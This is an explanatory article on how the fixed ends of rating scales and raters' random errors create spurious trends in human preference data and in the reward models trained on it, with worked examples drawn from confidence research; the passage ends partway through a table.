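# Bounded rating scales and spurious patterns in human preference data

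## How ratings become a reward model

Companies train AI assistants partly on preference data, which are people's judgments of how good a language model's answer is or which of two answers is better. Most of these judgments are made on bounded scales, which have fixed limits. For example, a rater can't give more than 5 out of 5 or claim more than 100% certainty. Raters also make random errors, so the same person may rate the same answer differently on another day. Together, the limits of the scale and these random errors can produce regular patterns that don't reflect what any rater thinks, and a model trained on the data can learn those patterns too. Psychologists who study confidence judgments had debated this problem for decades before people began rating chatbots.

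Developers usually turn people's opinions into model behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. It replaces the raters in the last step, which produces more answers than they could ever read, so the assistant learns from any errors in its scores.

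### Forms of feedback

The simplest feedback is a rating of one answer on its own. A typical five-point scale runs from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent", with a short description at each step. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used a finer scale. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and rate each answer by dragging a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but never showed it, so that one score would not anchor the next. The team wanted to record how strongly people prefer an answer, and noted that ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. They also acknowledged that using a slider takes more thought, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same ratings in experiments on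 tuning models to individual users.

In a graded comparison, the rater sees two answers and reports which is better and by how much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from Nvidia, used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The team left out zero to prevent neutral ratings, so raters could avoid choosing only by marking both answers invalid. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept that scale for more than 40,000 further pairs. Other teams allow ties. The five-point scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, has "about the same" in the middle.

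A rater can also state a probability, on either a half range or a full range. Confidence research mostly uses the half range. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe the standard task, in which a person decides whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, then gives a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100% (certainty). On a full range, a single number gives both the choice and the confidence. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), for example, an AI judge is prompted for the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that answer B is better than answer A. A reply of 0.2 carries the same information as choosing A and then stating 80%. However, an undecided rater is at the very bottom of the half range but in the middle of the full range.

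Researchers can sometimes check whether people's stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed claims after AI systems had argued about them, and gave their confidence on a scale of 0 to 100%. The researchers grouped the judgments by confidence and compared the confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. They couldn't check ratings of taste this way, such as which of two poems someone prefers, without first deciding whose opinion counts as correct.

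### From judgment to training target

A rating of a single answer needs the least conversion. The developer trains the reward model to predict the number by regression, shrinking the squared error

$$(r(x, y) - \text{rating})^2$$

on average over the data, where $r(x, y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The score that minimises this average is the mean rating that raters give to such an answer, including any distortion in that mean.

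A comparison gives an order and no level, so it calls for another target. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert shows that this is equivalent to minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs.

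Suppose a rater gives answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, and a partly trained reward model scores them 4.5 and 3.5. Under regression, each answer has a squared error of 0.25, since both scores are half a point too high. Bradley–Terry uses only the fact that the rater scored A above B. The reward gap is 1, so the predicted probability of that preference is $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Lowering both scores by half a point reduces the regression loss to zero but leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, because it depends only on the gap. If training then widens the gap to 3, the Bradley–Terry loss falls to 0.05 and the regression loss rises again.

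Regression trains the reward model on targets that never go above the top rating or below the bottom one. Bradley–Terry scores have no such limits, but the gap between two answers' scores depends on the share of raters who agree, which can't exceed 100%. If 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1. It rises to about 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. If every rater prefers A, no finite gap fits best.

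Stated probabilities fit the same formula. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) covers cases where a vote among raters or a score from an AI judge gives the probability that one answer is better, such as 70%. A developer can train towards 0.7, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85, or can treat whichever answer is above 50% as the winner and discard the probability.

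Choosing between regression and Bradley–Terry makes little difference on RewardBench, the usual benchmark, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label on the same prompts and answers and trained the same base model on each. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0, and plain Bradley–Terry scored 91.5, or 92.7 when it started from the regression model. Because RewardBench measures only the order of the scores, a reward model could squeeze all its scores towards the middle without lowering its result, as long as every pair stayed in the same order.

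Developers also commonly turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a prompt's top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. This may lose information. For the HelpSteer2 data, raters scored both answers from 1 to 5 and then compared them. The two sets of judgments correlate at 0.90, yet where two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons pick up differences too fine for a five-point scale. That is plausible, but some of the 45.5% may well be noise that the procedure made look like a consistent preference. Raters had no tie option, three to five of them judged each pair, and the team kept the three votes that agreed best. If three raters chose at random between "slightly better" and "slightly worse", all three would agree a quarter of the time. With five raters, the three best-matched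 votes would always agree.

The opposite conversion, from graded comparisons to binary labels, discards more information. Many pipelines collect graded comparisons but keep only the direction, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label. Lambert describes early work that gathered judgments on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal for training. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that current methods largely ignore the grades, apart from some ad hoc changes to the loss.

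Teams also filter the preference data. HelpSteer2-Preference excludes 10% of tasks because the raters disagreed too much, and 22% of samples because their ratings averaged zero. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trains and tests its reward model on 291 clear preferences out of 821 usable judgments. Such filters tilt the data towards pairs on which people agree. It is not obvious that this helps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study, low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still gave better results than leaving them out.

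### What the rater thinks and what the rater reports

All of these targets treat the recorded number as if it were the rater's opinion. It helps to pull the two apart. Latent quality is how good a rater takes an answer to be, before putting that judgment on a scale. The reported rating is the number or category that the rater then gives. Response error is the random deviation of the second from the first: a hand that stops the slider early, a moment's inattention, a shifting sense of what "4" means. In short:

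reported = latent + error, cut off at the ends

Juslin and colleagues use the same sum for confidence judgments, and observe that errors at the ends of the scale "have only one way to go". On a slider from 0 to 100, a rater who privately puts an answer at 95 and errs downwards by 10 reports 85. An upward error of 10 would give 105, but the slider stops at 100. On a 1 to 5 scale, the rater also has to round to a whole number.

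Latent quality is the rater's own judgment of an answer, not a measure of how good the answer really is. Two people who want different things from a poem can hold different latent judgments of it without either making an error, so response error is hard to infer from disagreement. Before any filtering, the HelpSteer2 raters had a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure reflects both differences of opinion and response errors, and an analyst can't tell from it how much of each there is.

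Asking the same person twice measures response error more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The sample is small, and the count is strict because a move to "about the same" registers as a change. Even so, participants did not repeat their preference in roughly a quarter of the "much better" cases, so response error is too large to ignore.

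### Two meanings of "easy"

Talk of difficulty in preference data runs two things together. An easy prompt is one on which most answers are good, so that ratings lie near the top of the scale. A clear-cut comparison is a pair of answers of which one is plainly better, so that raters mostly agree. People call both of them "easy", and they can pull in opposite directions, as some invented numbers show:

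| | Ratings of the two answers (0 to 100) | Choice between them |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, both answers good | 93 and 91 | Raters split almost evenly |
| Hard prompt, both answers poor | 14 and 11 | Raters split almost evenly |
| Clear-cut comparison | 80 and 30 | Nearly everyone picks the same answer |

If every model can name the capital of France, the prompt is easy but comparing the answers is very hard. Kirk and colleagues make the same distinction for their slider scores, separating answers that are all very good and similar from answers that are highly distinguishable. Very good, similar answers push ratings against the top of the scale, while highly distinguishable answers push agreement towards 100%, which is the limit that matters for Bradley–Terry scores and stated probabilities.

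Both kinds of crowding appear in real data. After each PRISM conversation, participants rated their favourite model on qualities such as factuality and fluency. These scores bunched towards 100, which must be partly because participants had already picked that model as the best. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the most difficult comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person.

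### Bias in the rater or in the measurement

Analysts who sort such data by difficulty often find a shift in the ratings that needs explaining. HelpSteer3-Preference has a mild example. Its English general-purpose, science and coding comparisons cluster around "better" on either side, while its multilingual ones cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations, but neither fully fits. The first is that the multilingual prompts may be simpler, which would leave less difference between the models' answers. However, the coding prompts came from the same source and do not cluster around zero. The second is that the multilingual raters, who came from a different vendor, may hedge more. But the older HelpSteer2 comparisons also cluster around zero, although their raters came from the vendor used for the more decisive HelpSteer3-Preference comparisons.

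Random error on a rating scale with ends can make ratings look biased. Suppose a team has a trusted reference score for every answer and finds that its raters score 6 points too low on easy prompts and 6 points too high on hard ones. The raters may be reluctant to give full marks for simple work and generous to failed attempts at hard work, but the pattern alone doesn't show this. Psychologists found a similar pattern in quiz answers, where people looked overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and named it the hard–easy effect. Juslin and colleagues replied that random error on such a scale is enough to produce this kind of pattern, even if every underlying judgment is unbiased.

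The team has to decide whether the raters or the measurement produced the trend, because the remedies conflict. Better instructions might help if the raters really are harsh on easy prompts, but if the measurement produced the trend, those instructions would teach careful raters a bias they never had. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, since a reward model that fits the average rating will reproduce the 6 points whatever their cause. The team can't identify that cause from the averages alone.

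## How the ends of a scale turn random error into a trend

In the middle of a scale, response error pushes ratings up about as often as down, so it mostly cancels out in the average. Near the top, where the scale cuts off upward errors, the average comes out too low, and near the bottom it comes out too high. The size of this scale-end effect depends on how large the errors are and how close the latent quality is to an end of the scale.

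### The average rating near the top

Let $m$ be the latent quality of an answer and $c$ the highest rating on the scale. Suppose the response error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, so about two thirds of errors fall within $s$ of zero. The rater reports $m$ plus the error, or $c$ if that sum exceeds $c$.

The distance from the latent quality to the end of the scale, counted in standard deviations, is

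$$a = \frac{c - m}{s}$$

The report stays below $c$ with probability $\Phi(a)$, which is the share of a standard bell curve lying to the left of $a$. In the remaining cases, with probability $1 - \Phi(a)$, the rater reports $c$. If the errors in the first group averaged zero, the expected rating would be $m\,\Phi(a) + c\,(1 - \Phi(a))$. But that group is missing the large upward errors, so the errors left in it average less than zero. Allowing for this takes off a further $s\,\varphi(a)$, where $\varphi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$:

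$$\text{expected rating} = m\,\Phi(a) + c\,(1 - \Phi(a)) - s\,\varphi(a)$$

Take a 1 to 5 scale with $s = 1$ and an answer that the rater privately puts at 4.8. Then $a = 0.2$, $\Phi(a) = 0.579$ and $\varphi(a) = 0.391$, so the expected rating is 4.8 × 0.579 + 5 × 0.421 − 0.391, or about 4.49. The bottom of the scale has a mirror-image effect, which raises low ratings. With both ends included, the results are:

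| Latent quality | Expected reported rating | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.621 | +0.021 |
| 3.4 | 3.379 | −0.021 |
| 4.0 | 3.917 | −0.083 |
| 4.8 | 4.493 | −0.307 |
| 5.0 | 4.601 | −0.399 |

Two pairs of answers can each differ by 0.8 in latent quality but by different amounts in their average ratings. For a mid-scale pair (2.6 and 3.4), the average ratings differ by about 0.76. For a pair on an easy prompt (4.0 and 4.8), they differ by only about 0.58. The raters are equally discerning and careful in both cases, but an analyst could easily conclude that they are less so on easy prompts.

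The gap shrinks because the curve linking latent quality to average rating flattens. Near the top, the fraction of a small latent difference that appears in the average rating is $\Phi(a)$, the chance that the report isn't cut off. That is 84% at a latent quality of 4.0, 58% at 4.8 and 50% at 5.0. The gap shrinks less when raters are less noisy. With $s = 0.5$, the two gaps are 0.80 and 0.69, and with no error both are 0.8, as long as the latent quality stays within the scale. Rounding to whole numbers hardly changes the result, since the gaps are 0.77 and 0.58 if raters with $s = 1$ pick the nearest category.

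Hiring more raters doesn't help, because the formula gives the value that the average settles on as raters are added. A thousand raters would only estimate the 0.58 more precisely. Similarly, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) found in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that averaging several ordinal measurements doesn't correct the errors that come from treating the categories as evenly spaced numbers. Ordinal categories have an order but no known distance between them.

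The flat part of the curve also carries less information, meaning that answers there place a respondent less precisely. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Diagnosing Ceiling Effects and Unstable Nonlinearity in Short Ordinal Scales*, studied a seven-item scale on which schoolchildren in a large international survey rated their own digital skills. Between the average child and a child two standard deviations above average, the scale lost 83% of its information in the younger grade and 95% in the older one. The problem was the scale rather than a shortage of data, since the survey covered more than 600,000 children with complete answers.

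Suppose a team's raters score 6 points too low on easy prompts and 6 points too high on hard ones. The same arithmetic can produce this trend even if their latent judgments are exactly right, at 95 for easy prompts and 5 for hard ones on a slider from 0 to 100. Response error with a standard deviation of about 21 points is enough to cause the whole pattern. That is a large error but not an absurd one, since Juslin and colleagues estimated about 14 points for confidence judgments on a scale only 50 points long.

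### Why agreement rises near the ends

The ends also limit how widely ratings can spread. If the ratings on a scale from $L$ to $U$ have mean $M$, their standard deviation obeys

$$\text{SD} \le \sqrt{(M - L)(U - M)}$$

Every rating $x$ lies between $L$ and $U$, so the product $(x - L)(U - x)$ is never negative, and neither is its average over all the ratings. Multiplying out that average and rearranging proves the limit. Ratings reach the limit only when every rater has picked one end of the scale or the other.

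On a 1 to 5 scale, the standard deviation can be at most 2 when the mean is 3, 1.73 when the mean is 4, and 0.87 when the mean is 4.8. At a mean of 5 it is zero, since everyone must have given a 5. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, draw such limits as "umbrella plots", named after the shape formed by the possible combinations of mean and standard deviation. The umbrella also has a lower edge. If whole-number ratings average 4.5, they can't all be the same, so the standard deviation is at least 0.5.

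Teams often take a small standard deviation as a sign that raters agree. Fünderich and colleagues cite earlier work on word and picture ratings that rejected this interpretation when samples have different means, because raters can disagree much more when the mean is near the centre of the scale than when it is near an end. A team that discards the prompts whose ratings vary most will tend to keep very easy and very hard prompts and lose those in the middle, even if its raters are equally reliable on all of them.

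The spread of ratings shrinks well before an answer reaches the end of the scale. In the worked example, where every rating carries the same response error, the standard deviation of the reported ratings is 0.95 for either mid-scale answer, 0.87 for the answer at 4.0 and 0.65 for the answer at 4.8. The ends of the scale therefore reduce the noise as well as the gap between the answers. Divided by the typical standard deviation of the two answers, the gap falls only from 0.80 mid-scale to 0.75 on the easy prompt. An analyst will find a clear drop in discernment using raw gaps but very little using standardised ones.

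Fünderich and colleagues show how this affects statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. They compared two groups, 192 people in total, whose means differed by half a point on a seven-point scale, and assumed the widest spread the scale allows. The test had about 80% power when the means were at the very top of the scale, but less than 25% when they were in the middle. These are worst cases, since real raters rarely split between the two extremes. Still, a team that tests for the same raw difference on prompts of varying difficulty may find it statistically significant on some and not on others because of where the means lie.

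One remedy is to divide the observed standard deviation by the largest one possible at that mean, as Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues (2018) do in *Sidelining the Mean*. In one of their examples, patients with borderline personality disorder have highly variable negative emotions, which is usually seen as a core feature of the condition, but this variability may come entirely from the patients' higher average level of those emotions. *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships* (2025) applies the same correction to the variance, dividing it by $(M - L)(U - M)$, the largest variance possible at mean $M$ on a scale from $L$ to $U$.

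The correction removes the limit, but it doesn't recover the response error. In the worked example, it works almost perfectly with $s = 1$, giving a ratio of 0.48 for the answer at 2.6 and 0.49 for the answer at 4.8. With $s = 0.5$ it overcorrects, and the ratio rises from 0.26 to 0.33, as if raters disagreed more about the better answer. The ordinary standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.36. Both trends are spurious, because raters have the same error for both answers.

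### What error does to stated probabilities

Confidence scales also have ends. Researchers usually check confidence judgments with a calibration curve, which plots the share of correct answers at each level of stated confidence. If people's reports are accurate, the curve is a diagonal line.

Response error rotates the calibration curve around the middle of the scale. Some people who report 100% are certain, but others privately hold a confidence of 90% and erred upwards. Nobody can have erred downwards to 100%, so the group is right less than 100% of the time, even if everyone's private confidence is perfectly accurate. On a scale from 50% to 100%, the group reporting 50% includes people who were privately at 60% and erred downwards, so it is right more than half the time.

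The table gives the curve for people whose latent confidence is accurate and evenly spread over the scale, and whose response error has a standard deviation of 14 points:

| Stated probability | Share correct, half range (50–100%) | Share correct, full range (0–100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 50% |
| 60% | 66% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 74% |
| 90% | 84% | 84% |
| 100% | 91% | 91% |

On the half range, these people look underconfident below about 75% and overconfident above it. This mixture is a useful warning sign because a general tendency to overstate confidence wouldn't produce underconfidence at the low end.

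The full range has no such warning sign, because the curve turns at its middle, 50%. Statements of 90% come true only 84% of the time, and by symmetry statements of 10% come true 16% of the time. Both look like overconfidence because the stated probability is too far from 50%. Juslin and colleagues call overconfidence and response error "perfectly confounded" on this format. An AI judge or a human rater who states probabilities on the full range could therefore look overconfident across the whole scale through response error alone.

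Grouping questions by difficulty produces the hard–easy effect. On very easy questions, latent confidence is close to 100%, so random error mostly lowers the reported confidence, and its average falls below the share of correct answers. On very hard questions, latent confidence is close to 50%, the bottom of the scale, so error mostly raises the reported confidence and its average is too high. The same people can therefore look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident when they report 100%, because the first analysis groups answers by difficulty and the second groups them by reported confidence.

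The limits of the scale force part of the pattern, whatever model of error is assumed. Someone who gets half the questions right can't report an average confidence below 50%, so they can only look accurate or overconfident. Someone who gets every question right can only look accurate or underconfident. Juslin and colleagues describe two extremes. If reports are perfectly accurate and free of error, overconfidence doesn't change with difficulty. If people scatter their reports evenly over the scale whatever the question, overconfidence falls by one percentage point for each percentage point increase in the share of correct answers, and crosses zero when that share is 75%. Real data should fall between these extremes. Differences in how people use the scale shift the results in the same direction as response error.

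Juslin and colleagues fitted their error model to almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory to estimate how much of the hard–easy effect comes from the ends of the scale. The model predicted that the ends alone would produce 6 points of overconfidence on a set of questions with half the answers correct, and 6 points of underconfidence on a set with all of them correct. In their data, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in the share correct. After they removed the predicted scale-end effect, the drop was 4.1 points, so the ends accounted for about a third of the trend.

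That third is uncertain. The estimate rests on 17 sets of questions, and the margin of error on each slope is about 3 points either way. The fit also assumes that people's underlying judgments are accurate, which the authors acknowledge is a strong simplification. Under that assumption, the model can explain a rotated calibration curve only as response error. If some people really do hold exaggerated beliefs, the model will count part of the exaggeration as response error and remove too much.

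### Interactions that depend on the scale

An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, a team might find that longer answers get higher ratings, but that the advantage is smaller on easy prompts. If the better answer in each pair of the worked example is also the longer one, length adds 0.8 to latent quality on every prompt, but it raises ratings by 0.76 mid-scale and 0.58 on the easy prompt. The 0.18 difference is an interaction between length and difficulty that exists only on the rating scale. The same could happen with two models instead of two lengths, or with two groups of raters, one more generous than the other.

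This is one case of a wider problem, which Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate with a 100 km drive in their paper *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so the two increases are equal when measured in speed but very different when measured in time. An interaction is removable if it disappears under some transformation of the scale that preserves the order of the values. They stress that floors and ceilings are only the most visible source of such interactions. Any curved relation between what people think and what researchers record can create or hide one.

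Preference data can be measured on different scales, and the choice matters even when no rating is near an end. Suppose length widens the reward gap in a Bradley–Terry model by 0.5 in favor of the longer answer. If raters would otherwise split evenly, the share choosing the longer answer rises from 50% to 62%. If 90% would already choose it, the share rises only to 94%. Length therefore appears to matter much less in clear-cut comparisons when its effect is measured in win rates, but equally in both cases when it is measured in reward gaps. The model assumes the logistic curve that links the two scales, so an equal effect on reward gaps doesn't prove that length has a constant effect on raters' opinions.

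Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which conclusions hold when the curve relating the underlying quantity to the measured score is unknown. He imagined a memory experiment in which people seem to forget faster in one condition than in the other, and drew three possible curves relating the quality of a memory to the chance of a correct answer. All three rise throughout and flatten towards the top. The difference in forgetting remained under one curve, vanished under another, and reversed under the third.

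If an analyst knows only that the curve always rises, a crossover is the only kind of interaction that is safe to interpret. For example, raters might prefer longer answers on hard prompts and shorter ones on easy prompts, and no transformation that preserves order can undo that reversal. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) states a related rule in its subtitle. A design with two factors at two levels each has three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction, and the smallest is always uninterpretable. In the worked example, the smallest effect is the interaction.

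Because the curve flattens near the top of the scale, it shrinks gaps between ratings there and can't explain a gap that is larger. If length adds 0.5 to ratings on moderately easy prompts and 0.7 on very easy ones, its effect on latent quality must also be larger on the very easy ones. The same would be true even if the two gaps were equal. This holds only if all the average ratings lie in the upper half of the scale, because the curve also flattens near the bottom.

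The argument so far assumes that the same curve applies to every answer. In the cut-off formula, however, the curve depends on $s$, which can differ between answers. Suppose raters privately put a short answer at 4.7 and a long one at 4.8, but find the long one harder to judge, so that $s$ is 0.5 for the short answer and 1 for the long one. On the 1 to 5 scale, the short answer averages 4.62 and the long one 4.49, so a reward model trained by regression on those averages would learn the wrong order. Liddell and Kruschke demonstrate such inversions for ordinal ratings, along with false effects and missed real ones, and show that the same errors occur in tests of interactions. They also surveyed three leading psychology journals and found that every article that mentioned Likert scales (the usual agree–disagree format) and analysed ordinal data had treated the categories as evenly spaced.

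Analysts can write down a curve and test it, as Aktepe and Heck (2025) did in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*. They studied the finding that people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before. Repetition seems to matter most for ambiguous statements and much less for obviously true or false ones. Aktepe and Heck assumed that each statement has a latent plausibility, which a normal curve converts into the chance of a "true" response. They then used data from two earlier experiments to compare four accounts of how repetition changes plausibility. If all four start out equally likely, the account in which repetition adds the same amount for every statement has a probability of 0.982 on one dataset and 0.996 on the other.

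Their estimate for the second dataset shows how a constant effect can look so uneven. By itself, the effect would raise acceptance of a statement from 50% to about 63%, but from 98% to only about 99%. Aktepe and Heck show that the result still depends on the chosen curve, since an effect that is constant under the normal curve becomes larger for extreme statements under a logistic one. The data therefore support a simple account on one particular scale, and the choice of that scale must be justified separately.

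Ratings can pile up at the end of a scale without explaining an unwelcome result. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, recount a dispute over an experiment in which people judged moral lapses less harshly after reading words about cleanliness. A replication found no such difference. The original author, Simone Schnall, replied that so many people in the replication had given the maximum rating that a difference could not show. Other researchers found no effect when they reanalysed the ratings with rank-based tests, without the extreme ratings, and with a model that treats the top rating as a cut-off. One critic simulated ratings with the original effect built in and a similar pile-up at the top, and the standard test still detected the effect in 70% to 84% of runs. The ceiling probably reduced the replication's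 statistical power, but not by enough to make its result uninformative.

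## How sorting prompts by a noisy measure of difficulty creates a trend

In the data that Juslin and colleagues analysed, the ends of the scale accounted for about a third of the hard–easy effect. A similar trend can appear even when every rating is far from the ends, because of how analysts measure difficulty. They usually call a set of questions hard if people got few of them right, and they measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of questions people got right. Both measures therefore depend on that share. If bad luck lowers it, the set looks harder than it is, and the people who answered look more overconfident than they are. A correlation that arises because two variables share the same noisy measurement is called a linear dependency.

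### The same error in both variables

Juslin and colleagues illustrate the problem with four invented units, which could be four people or four topics. Every unit has a true accuracy of 75% and an average confidence of 75%, so nobody is biased and no unit is harder than another. Only the measured accuracy is off, by 5 points in one direction or the other:

| Unit | True accuracy | Average confidence | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
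|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 80% | −5 |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 70% | +5 |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 80% | −5 |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 70% | +5 |

Measured accuracy and apparent overconfidence have a correlation of −1 and a slope of −1. The trend crosses zero at 75% accuracy, close to where the hard–easy effect crosses zero in real data.

In practice, measured confidence contains errors too. If these are unrelated to the errors in measured accuracy, the correlation weakens but stays negative. The errors in accuracy are usually larger, partly because accuracy depends on which questions the researcher happened to pick. Juslin and colleagues conclude that it would be surprising if the correlation were not clearly negative.

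Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, work out how large the artefact is. They treat a test score as the sum of skill and luck. A lucky student scores higher by some amount $\varepsilon$ and overestimates their score by $\varepsilon$ less. If the true slope of overconfidence on skill is $\beta$, luck shifts the estimated slope by

$$-(1 + \beta)\,\frac{\text{Var}(\varepsilon)}{\text{Var}(\text{score})}$$

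Suppose skill and overconfidence are unrelated, so that $\beta$ is zero, and luck makes up half the variance in scores. The estimated slope will then be about −0.5, which could easily be mistaken for a strong psychological effect.

Research on AI models sometimes has the same design. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests six language models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It measures overconfidence in each language as a model's average confidence minus its accuracy, then orders the languages by that same accuracy and finds the most overconfidence where accuracy is lowest. The paper leaves open the possibility that the effect is purely statistical. Sorting the languages by popularity would avoid the shared error. The paper uses three popularity rankings but reports their correlations with confidence, which can't show whether confidence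 exceeded accuracy.

### When the trend has to appear

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), derived the exact conditions for a hard–easy effect. Let $d$ be the share of correct answers on a test, $f$ the average confidence and $OC = f - d$ the overconfidence. A hard–easy effect means that $d$ and $OC$ have a negative covariance across tests, so that one tends to be low where the other is high. Substituting $f - d$ for $OC$ gives

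$$\text{cov}(d, OC) = \text{cov}(d, f) - \text{var}(d) = \text{sd}(d)\,[\,\text{sd}(f)\,\text{corr}(d, f) - \text{sd}(d)\,]$$

A standard deviation can't be negative, so the sign depends on the bracket. The effect appears if and only if

$$\text{sd}(f)\,\text{corr}(d, f) < \text{sd}(d)$$

Merkle calls this condition necessary, but it is also sufficient. Dividing both sides by $\text{sd}(d)$ turns the left side into the slope of confidence on accuracy, so the effect appears whenever average confidence rises by less than one point for each extra point of accuracy.

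A correlation can't exceed 1, which gives a second condition that is easier to check. It is enough that

$$\text{var}(f) < \text{var}(d)$$

that is, that average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Someone whose confidence has nothing to do with the questions always shows the effect, because the correlation is zero. Merkle's example is the student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes.

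To see how often real people would meet the second condition, Merkle models a judge whose latent confidence on each question equals $t$, the true probability of being right, and whose response error has variance $\sigma^2$. Every test is a random draw from the same pool of questions. The two variances are then proportional to

$$\text{var}(d) \propto \text{var}(t) + E[t(1 - t)] \qquad\qquad \text{var}(f) \propto \text{var}(t) + \sigma^2$$

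with the same constant in both. The term $t(1 - t)$ is the variance of a single answer that is right with probability $t$, and $E$ denotes the average over questions. Average confidence therefore varies less than accuracy if

$$\sigma^2 < E[t(1 - t)]$$

If the true probabilities are evenly spread from 50% to 100%, or from 0% to 100%, the right side of the condition is 0.167. Estimates of the error variance from real data range from about 0.015 to 0.03. This means people's response error has a standard deviation of about 12 to 17 percentage points, which would have to reach 41 points to break the condition.

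Other spreads of difficulty lower the threshold, but not enough to matter. It is 0.145 if people are purely guessing on 30% of questions and certain on another 30%, and 0.089 on a full-range test where people know that most of the statements are false. The threshold falls to the level of real response error only when people are nearly certain about almost every question.

The derivation leaves out the limits of the confidence scale, so Merkle also ran simulations that included them. The effect appeared in all but 146 of 353,495 simulated datasets, and those 146 all had extreme settings for question difficulty.

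The threshold is also conservative, and Merkle notes that the effect can persist above it. In this model, for tests of $K$ questions, the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is exactly $-E[t(1 - t)]/K$. The error variance $\sigma^2$ does not appear because response error is unrelated to luck in the answers, so no amount of response error can remove the expected trend.

Perfect judgment can't remove the trend either. Even if $\sigma^2$ is zero and the judge reports the correct probability for every question, accuracy on a test differs from average confidence by chance. A judge with a 70% chance of being right on each of ten questions won't always get exactly seven. If accuracy exceeds average confidence by $\varepsilon$, then $d = f + \varepsilon$ and $OC = -\varepsilon$. Lucky answers therefore make the test look easy and the judge look underconfident, and unlucky answers do the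 opposite. With true probabilities spread evenly from 50% to 100%, the slope of $OC$ against $d$ is −0.89. Longer tests don't change the slope in this model, because the real differences between tests shrink as fast as the chance differences.

Merkle concludes that we can't tell how good a judge is from the presence of the effect. That seems right, but the size of the effect may still be informative. If every test comes from one pool, the tests differ in difficulty only by chance, so most of the variation in accuracy comes from luck. Researchers often compare tests that differ systematically in difficulty, and luck then accounts for less of the variation. A slope of −0.89 in such a study would need further explanation.

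### Five votes on every pair

The same thing happens when a team checks a reward model against a handful of votes. Suppose that for every pair of answers in a dataset, 80% of all possible raters would prefer answer A. Five raters vote on each pair, and a perfect reward model predicts 80% every time. The number of votes for A follows a binomial distribution:

| Votes for A | Share of pairs | Observed preference for A | Model's prediction | Apparent overconfidence |
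|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 100% | 80% | −20 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | 20.5% | 60% | 80% | +20 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 20% | 80% | +60 |
| 0 | 0.03% | 0% | 80% | +80 |

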